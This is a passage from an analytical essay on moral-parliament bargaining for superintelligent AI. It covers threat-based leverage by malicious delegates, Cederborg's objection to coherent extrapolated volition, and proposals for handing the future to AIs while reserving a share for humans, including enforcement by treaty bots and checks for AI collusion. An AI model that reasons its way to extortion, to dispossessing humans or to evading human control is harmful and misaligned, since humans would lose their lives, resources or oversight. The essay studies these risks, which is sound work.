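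Trades across universes require that other universes exist and contain agents who reason in similar ways and can predict one another. Commenters on the post questioned whether we have any reason to believe in those universes, and one couldn't see how anyone benefits from goods made in a universe they can never visit. The reply was that some people care about what happens in other universes. A total utilitarian plausibly would, but under a theory that only forbids the AI itself to kill, what happens elsewhere might not matter.

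### Total views that wouldn't sell

The trade also assumes that the total view's stakes keep growing with the size of the universe. A view that values additional welfare only up to some limit might reach that limit in the small universe. Controlling the large one would then be worth no more to it, and it would gain nothing from the trade. The same is true of a view that measures value per unit of the universe's resources rather than total value.

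A weaker limit wouldn't prevent the sale. If the large universe is worth only twice as much as the small one, the total view in the two-universe example still gives up all of the small universe in return for 87.5% of the large one, which raises its expected score from 0.75 to 0.875. The gain is modest, so a small doubt about whether the other side would honour the deal could stop it.

Dai thought that different ways of measuring value across a universe should have separate delegates. In the discussion of his 2018 follow-up, he guessed that more than 80% of the delegates in his own parliament who cared about astronomical waste would consider a universe with 10^(10^120) operations at least 100 times as valuable as one with 10^120. Another participant said 50% or 60%. On either estimate, some delegates would keep their votes in our universe, and they would be well placed to acquire the votes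 of delegates who wanted to trade theirs away. The parliament could lose its unlimited total utilitarians and still have a majority that wanted to fill our universe with digital minds.

The follow-up, *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (Dai 2018), accepts that a total utilitarian "may not buy that argument" and proposes other ways to find value outside our universe. For example, we might be living in a simulation run in a much richer universe, and a superintelligent descendant of ours might find a way out. Or beings elsewhere might base their choices on predictions of our choices. Dai suggests that such a superintelligence could spend some of our universe's resources searching for these opportunities.

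If this search has any real chance of success, it undermines the original trade. The AI could use resources in our universe to affect much larger ones, so votes here would no longer be nearly worthless to the total view, and its delegate would want to keep them. Humans would then be competing for energy and matter with the search. They would need only a tiny part of what is available, but a delegate who thought that a slightly longer search might gain 3^^^3 operations' worth of welfare could be reluctant to give up even that.

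## Delegates who gain by threatening harm

A delegate who decided alone might use the universe's resources in a way that is far worse than getting nothing, according to every other theory. Under some disagreement points, the delegate gains from this because the other delegates will concede a great deal to avoid deadlock.

### A punishing theory with 1% credence

Suppose the AI has 1% credence in a theory on which nearly everyone deserves endless torment for rejecting a certain creed. The theory's delegate also wants to fill the universe with shrines, but cares less about that than about the torment. For simplicity, the theories with the other 99% of the credence form a single bloc with a shared plan.

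| Outcome | Bloc's score | Punishing theory's score |
|---|---|---|
| The bloc's plan gets all resources | 1 | 0 |
| Shrines get all resources, without torment | 0 | 0.2 |
| Torment for nearly everyone | −1,000 | 1 |

Under random dictatorship, the bloc's expected score is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000), or −9.01. If the punishing theory's delegates would only build shrines, the bloc would expect 0.99. A 1% chance of torment therefore lowers its score at deadlock by 10, although its ordinary stakes run only from 0 to 1. The bloc would rather give up every star, for a score of 0, than let the lottery go ahead.

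The punishing delegate scores 0.01 at deadlock, so it accepts any deal that gives shrines at least 5% of the resources. The bloc would concede 100%. If g is the fraction that goes to shrines, the weighted Nash formula maximises

(10.01 − g)^0.99 × (0.2g − 0.01)^0.01

which peaks at about g = 0.15. The delegate gets fifteen times the share it would get if it could only build shrines. If the bloc scored torment at about −9,500, the delegate would get everything.

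Without the exponents, −1,000 is enough for the punishing theory to get everything, which would leave humans with no food or energy. The exponents make random dictatorship count credence twice, which seemed a good reason to drop them, but here that double counting restrains the punishing theory.

The concession could itself be harmful. Suppose the delegate had no interest in shrines but would settle for a milder punishment, which it scores at 0.3 and the bloc scores at −4. The unweighted formula then selects the milder punishment with certainty. The weighted formula gives it a 5.3% chance in return for eliminating the 1% chance of full torment. Both sides prefer either deal to deadlock, so the parliament is working as designed.

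### Which disagreement points have this fault

The table applies the weighted formula to the shrine example from four starting points.

| What happens if the talks fail | Bloc's score at deadlock | Punishing theory's score at deadlock | Share of resources for shrines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | −9.01 | 0.01 | 15% |
| Worst-case point | −1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Proportional ownership | −9.01 | 0.01 | 15% |
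| Status quo, with no torment and idle resources | 0 | 0 | 1% |

The worst-case disagreement point is the most dangerous because it makes torment the bloc's starting position, however improbable the punishing theory is. Even with a credence of 0.1%, that theory would get everything. Taking the worst scores only from the Pareto frontier doesn't help, because the punishing theory's favourite outcome is on that frontier.

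The ownership row assumes that harm is proportional to the resources spent on it, so an owner of 1% of the resources can do 1% of the damage. This may be too optimistic. If tormenting everyone took few resources, that owner could do most of the damage alone. Even if harm is proportional to resources, the punishing theory would get everything in the marketplace of Kaczmarek and colleagues, which has no exponents.

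As a remedy, a moral marketplace could forbid representatives to use their resources to harm others, just as property law doesn't entitle people to stab others with knives they own. But representatives of different theories disagree about what harm is. When Jane's total utilitarian representative pays for a fertility charity, her anti-natalist representative believes that every resulting birth harms someone.

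Under random dictatorship, the AI could make a similar repair by forbidding the winning theory to choose anything that the others score below zero. The punishing theory would then build shrines if it won, the bloc would score 0.99 at deadlock, and the share for shrines would fall back to 1%. But someone has to decide where zero is. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume no privileged zero point for any theory. If zero were set at an empty universe, a strong negative utilitarian would score almost every inhabited universe below zero.

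The status quo avoids the problem because a delegate can't make the status quo worse by having crueller wishes. Extinction with all resources wasted would also limit the shrines to 1%, though it gives a veto to any delegate that wants an empty universe. But the status quo doesn't protect against harm already under way, since a delegate that approves of the harm can refuse any deal that ends it.

### Cederborg's objection

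Thomas Cederborg found this fault in coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very advanced AI should do. The proposal concerns disagreements between people rather than between moral theories. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would act only to the extent that most of them would then agree.

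The Arbital page adds that this need not mean a majority vote, and cites Bostrom's parliament. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so even a small group strongly opposed should be able to prevent it.

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, argues that a parliament of this kind also empowers people who want to hurt others. He assumes that every human has a delegate who represents that person's interests perfectly, and that the delegates vote once on which successor AI to build. In his scenario, a tiny number of fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. As in Bostrom's version, the delegates negotiate in the false belief that each vote for an option gives it some chance of winning.

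The heretics' delegates therefore treat a few votes for the maximum punishment as a real danger. The fanatics would trade a small chance of it for a large chance of a lesser punishment, and most heretics would accept that trade. Most delegates then vote for the lesser punishment, and it wins, even though the maximum punishment could never have won with so few votes. The false belief was supposed to make majorities compromise, but it leads this majority to vote for its own punishment. Cederborg notes that without the belief, any narrow majority would have unlimited power.

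The lesser punishment could still be horrific. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10^15 subjective years. He says the only requirement is that a clever AI could think of something far worse to threaten. He has since written that successfully implementing the proposal would have been "massively worse than extinction".

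Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023. He imagines that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, random dictatorship gives everyone else an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. Giving the 1% the entire future would be worth 0 to everyone else, which is slightly better. Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason not to start negotiations from random dictatorship.

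His calculation gives the most the others would concede, and they might concede less under a bargaining rule. If the bloc in the shrine example scored torment at −100, shrines would get about 6% of the resources under the weighted formula and about 53% under the unweighted one. Cederborg's claim that there is almost no limit to the lesser punishment also needs qualifying. If one person in a billion is a fanatic, the maximum punishment must be roughly a billion times worse than the lesser one before the heretics will accept the exchange. Anyone who thinks there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be would refuse at some point. But the fault doesn't depend on enormous numbers. A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggested that it could arise among five people, one a sadist, choosing between cake and spanking.

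The simplest reply is to exclude malicious theories from the parliament. An AI that gave these theories very little credence would already limit their influence, but even a tiny credence can still matter when the possible harm is large enough. It is also hard to say which theories are malicious. The total view and strong negative utilitarianism could both lead to the end of humanity, though neither treats harming people as a goal in itself.

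Cederborg proposes filtering preferences instead. A preference about a person would count only if it expressed concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics would no longer count, so they couldn't use it to extract the lesser punishment.

Applied to moral theories, this rule would strongly protect humans from being killed. The total view's preference for killing and replacing them would not count without their approval, even if the AI had 90% credence in that view. It is less clear that the rule would protect their resources, because a preference for using all sunlight to run digital minds isn't obviously a preference about Steve, even though he would starve. The rule might also discount a preference for locking up a violent man, unless the AI treated it as a preference about his potential victims.

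### Threats made only for leverage

Cederborg's fanatics want the harm they would do, but a delegate might also threaten harm it doesn't want, only to get a better deal. Nash's 1950 rule takes the disagreement point as given. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends the rule to cases in which threats matter. Each party first commits to a threat that it must carry out if they fail to agree. The two then bargain, with the pair of threats as the disagreement point.

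For example, suppose A and B have 10 units to divide and value every unit equally. If A scores a at deadlock and B scores b, the unweighted formula gives A

(10 + a − b)/2

With both scores at zero, A and B get 5 each. Now A threatens to do something that would leave A 1 unit worse off and B 5 units worse off. A's share rises to 7, although A has no wish to carry out the threat. If B answers with a threat that would leave B 1 unit worse off and A 3 units worse off, A gets 6 and B gets 4. Each threat increases the share of the party making it because it would hurt the other party more.

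Credence exponents change that condition. A theory with credence p gains from a threat only if the harm to the other side, divided by the harm to itself, is greater than (1 − p)/p. At 1% credence, the other side's harm must be more than 99 times its own. At 90%, a theory can gain from a threat that would harm it almost nine times as much as its target. The exponents therefore shift the incentive to threaten from improbable theories to probable ones.

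Threats could raise or lower the human share. In the model with 10% credence in the human-protecting view and the disagreement point at (0, 0), humans get 0.033% of all resources. Suppose the total view's delegate threatens to torment the existing humans, which would be only slightly bad on the total view because they are a tiny part of the welfare at stake. If this outcome scores −1,000 on the human-protecting view, the human share falls to about 0.001%. But a human delegate that cared nothing for digital minds could threaten to fill the universe with digital minds in agony. If that outcome scored −1,000 on the total view, the human share would rise to about 1%. If both delegates made their threats, the human share would return to 0.033%. A rights-based delegate that objected to tormenting anyone could not make such a threat, so it would be at a disadvantage.

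Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail among delegates, and a rule against threats of this kind is easy to write. The AI's designers can fix the disagreement point themselves and give the delegates no opportunity to choose threats. People or states that bargain with each other have no such designer, but even they have trouble enforcing threats, since a party may not want to carry out a costly threat once it has failed. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcement is much less of a problem when the parties interact repeatedly and can sign contracts than in Nash's original one-off model. In a moral parliament, only the AI could carry out a delegate's threat, and it could refuse.

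However, a ban on blackmail would not stop the punishing delegate, because that delegate is only describing truthfully what its theory would do if it won the draw, not making a special threat. Only a different disagreement point, or a limit on what the winner may do, removes the delegate's advantage.

### Threats between groups with real power

The danger is greater when the bargainers are separate groups that can carry out their own threats. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse consider how such groups might divide the future, and are optimistic about the possible gains from moral trade. If most people want a fairly familiar kind of utopia and a minority are total utilitarians, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other accessible galaxies. Each group would then get a future close to the best it could imagine.

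Threats could destroy much of this benefit. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suspect that people with the correct moral view would be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

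Threats that someone does carry out could be worse still, because producing harm may take far fewer resources than producing an equal amount of good. Some moral views also count goods and harms separately, with a limit on each. Suppose all the good in the universe can be worth at most 1, and all the harm at worst −1. A rich civilisation that used a small fraction of its resources to carry out threats might reach both limits, and its future would then be worth 0 overall. If harm had no limit, the future could be worse than extinction.

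These conclusions are conditional. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't estimate how often groups would carry out threats, and they say they haven't studied threats in depth. They note that researchers publish little on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make threats more likely. They also doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable.

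They recommend trying hard to prevent destructive threats, even at some sacrifice, and giving a small fraction of all resources to views that are easy to satisfy. A human-protecting view would benefit from both. It needs the protection from threats as well as the resources, because a group that could meet every human's needs with a tiny share of its resources could probably also threaten them all with a small share.

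If groups can't prevent threats, they might still agree to make them less destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies ways to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, is developing what it calls safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that leave everyone better off, whatever those strategies originally were. For example, A and B could agree that if their talks fail, A will do something that makes B lose 2 units instead of 5, while both keep bargaining as if B would lose 5. A gets the same deal as before if the talks succeed, and B loses less if they fail.

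The Center warns that AIs might not adopt such agreements. An AI that can make binding commitments might lock itself into a strategy that rules them out, and several AIs might commit to demands that can't all be met.

Safe Pareto improvements would help much less inside a single AI's parliament. The Nash formula selects a deal whenever one would benefit every delegate, so the threatened harm usually never happens. The other delegates still lose what they concede to prevent it, and safe Pareto improvements don't change that loss because they don't shift bargaining power. They could reduce the harm if the delegates deadlocked, but a delegate that wanted the suffering for its own sake would have no reason to accept a milder substitute unless the others offered it something in return.

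## Published proposals for dividing the future between humans and other minds

Several writers have proposed ways to share the future between humans and digital minds. They mostly chose their figures by judgement rather than from a bargaining formula, and they rarely specify what would happen if the two sides failed to agree. The proposed human share ranges from one planet to a tenth of everything within reach.

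### Bostrom's preserve

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers telling an AI to work out what is morally right and then do it. If the AI concluded that the right act is always the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, it might turn the accessible universe into hedonium, which is matter organised to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die. Bostrom suggests letting the AI have everything except a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and animals could build civilisations that might last for billions of years. A hundred billion other galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure.

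The AI in Bostrom's scenario knows which moral theory is true, so the compromise is between morality and what humans want for themselves, rather than between moral theories as in a moral parliament. Bostrom admits that anyone who prefers the preserve doesn't put morality first unconditionally. Humans also set the terms, because they are still choosing what the AI will value. An AI that was unsure about morality could reach the same division on moral grounds alone, but humans might then have no say in it.

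The mathematician Olle Häggström disputes Bostrom's claim that the loss from keeping the Milky Way as a preserve is small "in fractional terms". In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), he points out that the decision affects only the Milky Way, so the other galaxies seem irrelevant to it, just as nobody excuses a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. The preserve might hold 10^24 thriving beings where there could have been 10^45 even happier ones, which by utilitarian standards would be far worse than every crime in human history. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but he doubts that it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

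The objection is strong against someone who is certain of utilitarianism and has nothing to gain by conceding. It is weaker in a parliament, where the total view's delegate must also consider the other galaxies. If giving up the Milky Way reduces the risk of losing the other hundred billion galaxies by more than one in a hundred billion, the delegate gains in expectation. Once that risk has gone, the objection is strong again.

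### Shares from 0.01% to 10%

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans. Policy B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, their term for beings that derive far more well-being from resources than humans can. Policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. C is about 99.99% as good as B on the total view. They suggest that C may also be more than 90% as good as A from an ordinary human perspective, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

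Their implicit disagreement point is a gamble in which one side gets the whole future. Let q be the chance that the super-beneficiaries get it. If each side values the other's victory at zero, C is better than the gamble on the total view when q is below 99.99%, and better for humans when q is above 10%. Both sides therefore gain from the deal when q is between 10% and 99.99%.

Shulman and Bostrom don't derive the 0.01% share for humans from a credence, and it is low by the standards of a moral parliament. If that share gives a human-protecting view exactly 90% of what the view could get, the weighted Nash formula, with the worst case as its disagreement point, would choose 0.01% only if credence in the view were about 0.1%. At 10% credence, humans would get about 0.11%.

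In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively list three minimums for humans. They consider the case for the first strongest and the case for the third weakest. The first is that everyone should have access to a fantastically good life. The second is that everyone should have at least one quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources. The third is that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of those resources, such as 10%, with broad distribution. For about eight billion people, the second minimum comes to 0.0008% of the total, so a 10% share is 12,500 times as large.

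The second minimum assumes that no extraterrestrials have a claim to the same resources. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom argues that human civilisation is probably not alone in the cosmos, and that insisting on our own norms no matter what may be objectionable and unwise. If he is right, humans and their digital successors may not be entitled to divide the whole universe between them.

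### Handing over the rest

Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at Forethought, makes the most detailed recent proposal in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, published under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog (2026). He argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. They would first have to show that they were aligned, coherent, good at philosophy, far more intelligent than people and willing to keep revising their values. They would also need a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company.

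These AIs would follow objective moral truths if there are any. Otherwise, they would act like a parliament of the theories that humans would hold after ideal reflection. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of 50% for the total view, 30% for a person-affecting view and 20% for critical-level theories, on which an extra happy life is good only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. Each theory's representation share is the proportion of people who would accept it, not the probability that it is true. None of the three theories has a built-in ban on killing or dispossession. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't specify a voting rule or a disagreement point.

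A separate deal would give humans "unfettered control over the solar system and a big slice of resources", and the AIs would direct everything else. He doesn't say how big the slice would be.

If there is no deal, humans stay in charge. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise between reasonable theories would achieve less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that a future without moral guidance would achieve less than 10% as much as the compromise. On these numbers, continued human control is worth less than 1% of the best world. If value is proportional to resources, AIs that knew the moral truth would gain from any deal that gave them at least 1% of the universe, so humans could hold out for 99%. Humans have this bargaining power only while they can still refuse to hand over control.

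*Sanctuary for Humans* proposes reserving much less, one planet or solar system, as a guaranteed refuge for every human now alive. People who expect to survive whatever happens would be less biased when they decide what should fill the rest of the universe. The guarantee would not cover people born later, so it would protect individuals without necessarily preserving humanity.

The proposals are easier to compare when converted into numbers of galaxies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, well below Bostrom's estimate of 100 billion. The table uses the lower figure and assumes 100 billion stars per galaxy.

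| Proposal | Human share | Approximate size | Outcome without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctuary | One planet or solar system | At most 1 star in 400 billion billion | Humans choose, with a bias towards their own survival |
| Hand-off | The solar system and "a big slice" | At least 1 star | Humans stay in charge |
| Bostrom's preserve | The Milky Way | 1 galaxy | The AI converts everything |
| Second minimum in *Propositions* | One quadrillionth per person | 32,000 galaxies | Not specified |
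| Policy C | 0.01% | 400,000 galaxies | One side gets everything |
| Third minimum in *Propositions* | 10% | 400 million galaxies | Not specified |

On this scale, the human-protecting view in the earlier model was very demanding, since 4,000 galaxies, or one millionth of all resources, would only half satisfy it. If the solar system were enough to half satisfy the view, then with 10% credence and a worst-case disagreement point, the weighted formula would give humans about 7 billion stars, around 7% of the Milky Way.

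### Why both sides might agree

All these proposals assume that a human-protecting view is soon satisfied, while the total view loses only in proportion to what it gives up.

The two sides also differ in how much place and time matter to them. Bostrom and Shulman note that total views value good things equally wherever and whenever they happen, so the influence given to these views could mostly affect faraway galaxies in the distant future. Most people care about what happens near Earth and fairly soon. Bentham's Bulldog adds that reaching distant resources would take a very long time, which makes them even less valuable to anyone who cares little about the far future.

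Leaving room for humans need not slow the AIs' expansion much. A probe that could build copies of itself at each new star would already carry a vast amount of technical knowledge, and instructions to leave the human area alone would add almost nothing to it. If these instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, then after 10 billion light-years it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind a rival without them, or less than four days at close to the speed of light. The rival couldn't keep gaining from this lead forever, because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach. AIs that kept their bargain could therefore compete with AIs that made none, as long as they expanded first and used most of the resources later.

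But humans may not be so easily satisfied. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes an imaginary economy in which ten billion people share $100 trillion equally. Each person wants basic goods, which add less value the more they have, and simulations of themselves, which keep adding value at the same rate. If people don't coordinate, each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on simulations. In the model's units, the basics are worth 20 to each person and the simulations 240. Someone who received only $400 could buy the same basics but would get less than 8% of the total value.

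Forethought considers linear preferences of this kind reasonably likely. It also points out that when two parties with different goals both value resources linearly, trade can at most double what each would otherwise get. Policy C would then be a terrible deal for humans. A defender of a human-protecting theory can reply that people have a claim to good lives but not to endless copies of themselves. This reply defends the split as a moral compromise, but Shulman and Bostrom's 90% estimate is made from an ordinary human perspective, so it depends on what people would want.

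*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a small share would also limit how long humans could live and how far they could develop, because a given amount of matter supports only so much computation. People who hoped to grow into minds as powerful as the leading AIs would never catch up, and their small share would shrink further after the stars burned out. This is a serious objection to giving humans one solar system but a weaker one to giving them 400,000 galaxies, so it supports a larger share without ruling out a split.

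### Keeping the share

Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do well than to prevent one side from trampling the other later. Digital minds could soon form an enormous majority, and ordinary democratic principles would then give them control of taxes and property law. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that giving digital minds political rights is one of the more promising routes to a hand-off, but those rights would also give the new majority the power to abolish humanity's share of the future.

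The speed of a digital society makes this worse. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happened as often as they have historically, but on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. Suppose there is one upheaval per century and society runs a thousand times faster. There would then be one about every five weeks, or 800 in 80 years. If humans had a 99% chance of keeping their share through each upheaval, their chance of keeping it through all 800 would be about 0.03%.

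One advantage of a small share is that others would gain little by taking it. A society that seized the humans' 0.01% would become only 0.01% richer. But if humans can't defend themselves, seizing it would also be easy, so their safety depends on the AIs wanting to keep the bargain or someone else enforcing it.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement. Two parties that distrust each other could build one together, but this fails if either party can't detect a flaw the other has hidden in it. Alternatively, the less capable party could design the bot and the more capable one could inspect it. This would suit humans better, if they could design a strong enough bot. The best time to try would be before the gap in ability became too wide.

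Another possibility is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and pass this commitment on to their successors. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether engineering such a preference would be wrong, as engineering obedience in a child might be. They reply that programmers must give a machine some preferences anyway, and that a light-touch respect for humans need not cause the inner conflict it might cause in a person. They also compare humans to other minorities with expensive needs that many people think it acceptable to protect, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

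Goodwill may not be enough to protect humans if doing so takes resources. Many groups of digital minds might want humans to be safe but prefer that someone else fund their protection. Forethought finds this free-rider problem surprisingly hard to solve through voluntary contracts, partly because advanced minds could modify themselves to stop valuing whatever they were supposed to fund. Governments solve it by taxing everyone. Securing a share for humans might therefore require a government with power over the AIs, and most of that government's citizens would probably be digital.

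A further problem for the hand-off proposal is that its AIs are supposed to change their minds when they meet a good moral argument, and Häggström's objection could be one. Once the AIs had secured the distant galaxies, they would no longer need the deal, and would face his choice between 10^24 beings and 10^45. Bentham's Bulldog does exempt the area nearby from open-ended reflection, since he describes the deal as letting something like current human values govern it. AIs that gave weight to keeping promises would have a reason to respect this exemption even after they concluded that the space could hold more happiness. On a pure total view, the promise would bind them only while breaking it did more harm than good.

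He also proposes that an early hand-off should ideally be reversible, through a legal process like a constitutional convention. A legal right to take back control would be of little use if humans no longer had the means to exercise it. He suggests that governments could require leading AIs from different companies to agree on a plan, while human and AI investigators check for collusion. This should make it harder for one badly designed AI to take everything, but it would help less if the same argument persuaded all the AIs.

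### The value of nearby resources

The solar system is a negligible part of the reachable universe, but whoever controls it first may control much of what happens later. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* estimates that its resources could supply perhaps a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. A country or company that seized them could outgrow all its rivals without a war. The solar system is therefore worth much more to humans than the same amount of matter in another galaxy.

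Giving up nearby resources would also be a greater loss for the AIs, at least at first, because they need somewhere to build their first probes. The nearest star beyond the Sun is just over four light-years away, but if humans had the entire Milky Way, the AIs would have to travel about 2.5 million light-years to reach the nearest large galaxy. Galaxies keep moving out of reach while the AIs wait, so even patient AIs would lose resources through a delay. A sensible deal would let the AIs use a small part of the local resources for their first launches and leave the rest to humans.

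But the advantage of holding the solar system wouldn't last. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to space could soon dwarf a society without it and leave that society powerless in a conflict. Humans who kept only the solar system would eventually be in much the same position, surrounded by AIs with hundreds of billions of billions of times their resources. Humans would have the most leverage early on, which is another reason to set up enforcement before the expansion begins.

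"Unfettered control" may also be more than the other side can accept. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that humans might commit serious moral errors in their own area, but thinks this is worth accepting in exchange for good values elsewhere. A delegate who cared mainly about preventing suffering might reject that trade, because a single solar system could hold a vast number of tormented digital minds. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks future technology might let small groups threaten intergalactic civilisations, which would give the AIs a reason to monitor their human neighbours.

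Limited inspection might satisfy both sides. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector that examines a private computer, reports only whether it has found a crime, and then discards its memory of everything else. Humans would keep their privacy and most of their freedom but would have to accept some laws from outside.

### Objections to dispossession

Many rights-based theories imply that policy C would be wrong if it put every existing farm and house into a common pool, even if the owners became richer. As with proportional ownership, the remedy is to divide only what nobody owns. On the total view, this would sacrifice almost no value, because the distant galaxies have no owners. Someone who thinks unowned resources belong to all humans in common would still object. On that view, AIs would need humanity's consent to use those resources, and even the 10% minimum might be too little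 to offer in return.

Teslo (2026) raises a different objection in *Handing over humanity*, that even optimistic visions of the future leave little room for human self-determination. Giving humans extra galaxies would not resolve this, because people who hold a galaxy at someone else's discretion are still dependents.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that representative democracy is already a kind of hand-off. The comparison holds only if humans can remove the AIs as voters remove politicians, so it depends on his safeguard of reversibility. He also argues that refusing to share power would disenfranchise far more digital minds than a hand-off would disenfranchise humans. This reply is better, because anyone who bases political rights on being a person has to explain why digital persons should have none. But it supports sharing power more clearly than giving nearly all of it away. He further claims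 that benefits to billions of beings outweigh one human's loss of a vote, which will not persuade someone who thinks no benefit can justify taking away a right.

Some critics would prefer that nobody built the AIs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that not building superintelligent AI is the only alternative to a hand-off he knows of that is neither worse nor too unstable to last. If not building it is a real option, it is also a possible disagreement point, and humans should compare each proposed share with what they have now.

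They should also count the risk of human extinction along the way. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe of blissful AIs. Someone who valued the present world 95% as much as policy C would accept at most a 5% risk of extinction to reach it. On the total view, the present world is worth almost nothing compared with policy C, so almost any risk could be worth taking, especially if the digital minds would flourish even after humans died out.

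## What simulations and experiments show about moral compromise

No published experiment appears to have used a moral parliament to decide whether to spare humanity, or how much to give it. The nearest evidence comes from artificial agents in a toy trolley problem, Americans choosing between imaginary health policies, and a website that divides a charity budget. This evidence tests some of the rules an AI's parliament might use, but it can't be used to predict what that parliament would decide.

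### Artificial agents and the trolley

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained simple agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn reward. The agents moved around a small grid while a runaway trolley headed for between 1 and 10 people. An agent could divert the trolley towards a single bystander by standing on a switch. The utilitarian score depended on the number of people harmed, while the deontological score counted only harm the agent caused, so doing nothing scored best under deontology.

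Their first method, Nash voting, is named after the Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. It is different from the Nash bargaining solution. Each theory gets the same number of votes to use over a whole episode, and a neural network trained on that theory's scores casts them for or against each action. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total.

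In the switch problem, the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. Each network had only one decision to influence, so it spent its whole voting budget regardless of the stakes. Ecoffet and Lehman then put two trolley problems into one episode, without refilling the budgets or revealing in advance how many people would be on the second track. The networks now saved votes when few people were on the first track, and the outcome began to depend on the stakes, as it does in bundled bargaining.

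A second task added a large man whom the agent could push into the trolley's path, and put two people on the side track.

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Nash voting almost never chose to divert the trolley, which is the obvious compromise when many people are in its path. The network with more credence could always outvote the other, so it could get its preferred action without compromising. Agents compromised occasionally when the networks were trained against several possible opponents, with no information about which one they faced.

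The weighted Nash formula does much better here. With ten people on the track and the worst-case disagreement point, diverting the trolley gives utilitarianism a gain of 8 points and deontology a gain of 3. The formula selects diverting outright whenever credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and about 89%. The failure is therefore evidence against one voting game, not against bargaining in general.

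Ecoffet and Lehman's second method, variance voting, rules out strategic voting. It divides each theory's scores by how widely they typically vary between actions, weights them by credence and adds them up. Agents using this method did choose the compromise when the credences were fairly close, and they gave utilitarianism more influence as X rose. In a simplified calculation with one decision per episode, an agent facing the original switch problem would need 84% credence in utilitarianism to divert the trolley from two people, but only 37% to divert it from ten.

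This sensitivity to stakes depends on averaging the spread over many episodes with different values of X. If the agent measured the spread within a single choice between two options, each theory's preferred option would always score +1 and the other −1, and X would have no effect. An AI deciding whether to spare humanity has no natural series of similar cases to average over, so somebody would have to choose one, which raises the problem of small worlds again.

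Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the outcome of variance voting. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. The agents never chose it, but its presence made them do nothing in many cases where they would otherwise have saved the larger group. In the simplified calculation, the credence in utilitarianism needed to save ten people rises from 37% to 78%, because the wider range of utilitarian scores makes the difference between one death and ten count for little. The worst-case disagreement point has a similar fault. The doomsday action is easy to delete when every theory ranks it last, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend this fix to harder cases.

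They reject lotteries for agents that act repeatedly. Suppose an agent has 0.1% credence in a theory on which it should press a doomsday button, and it draws a new theory at every step. After 1,000 draws, the chance that it has pressed the button is about 63%. Drawing once, before deployment, would help with a single agent. But many teams might deploy agents, each with its own draw, and every revision of the credences would seem to require another draw.

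Ecoffet and Lehman also mention a possible link with threats, but do not test it. A network might steer the agent into situations that matter greatly to its rival, so that the rival uses up its votes.

These experiments are small. They use two competing theories with handwritten scores and a single training run for each variant, and they report the results mainly as plots, some from unstable training. They show that certain rules can fail, but not how often those rules would fail in a more complex environment. The trolley moves exactly one square at a time, so the experiments also avoid the unreliable predictions that worry Szabo and Modgil.

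### People choosing between health policies

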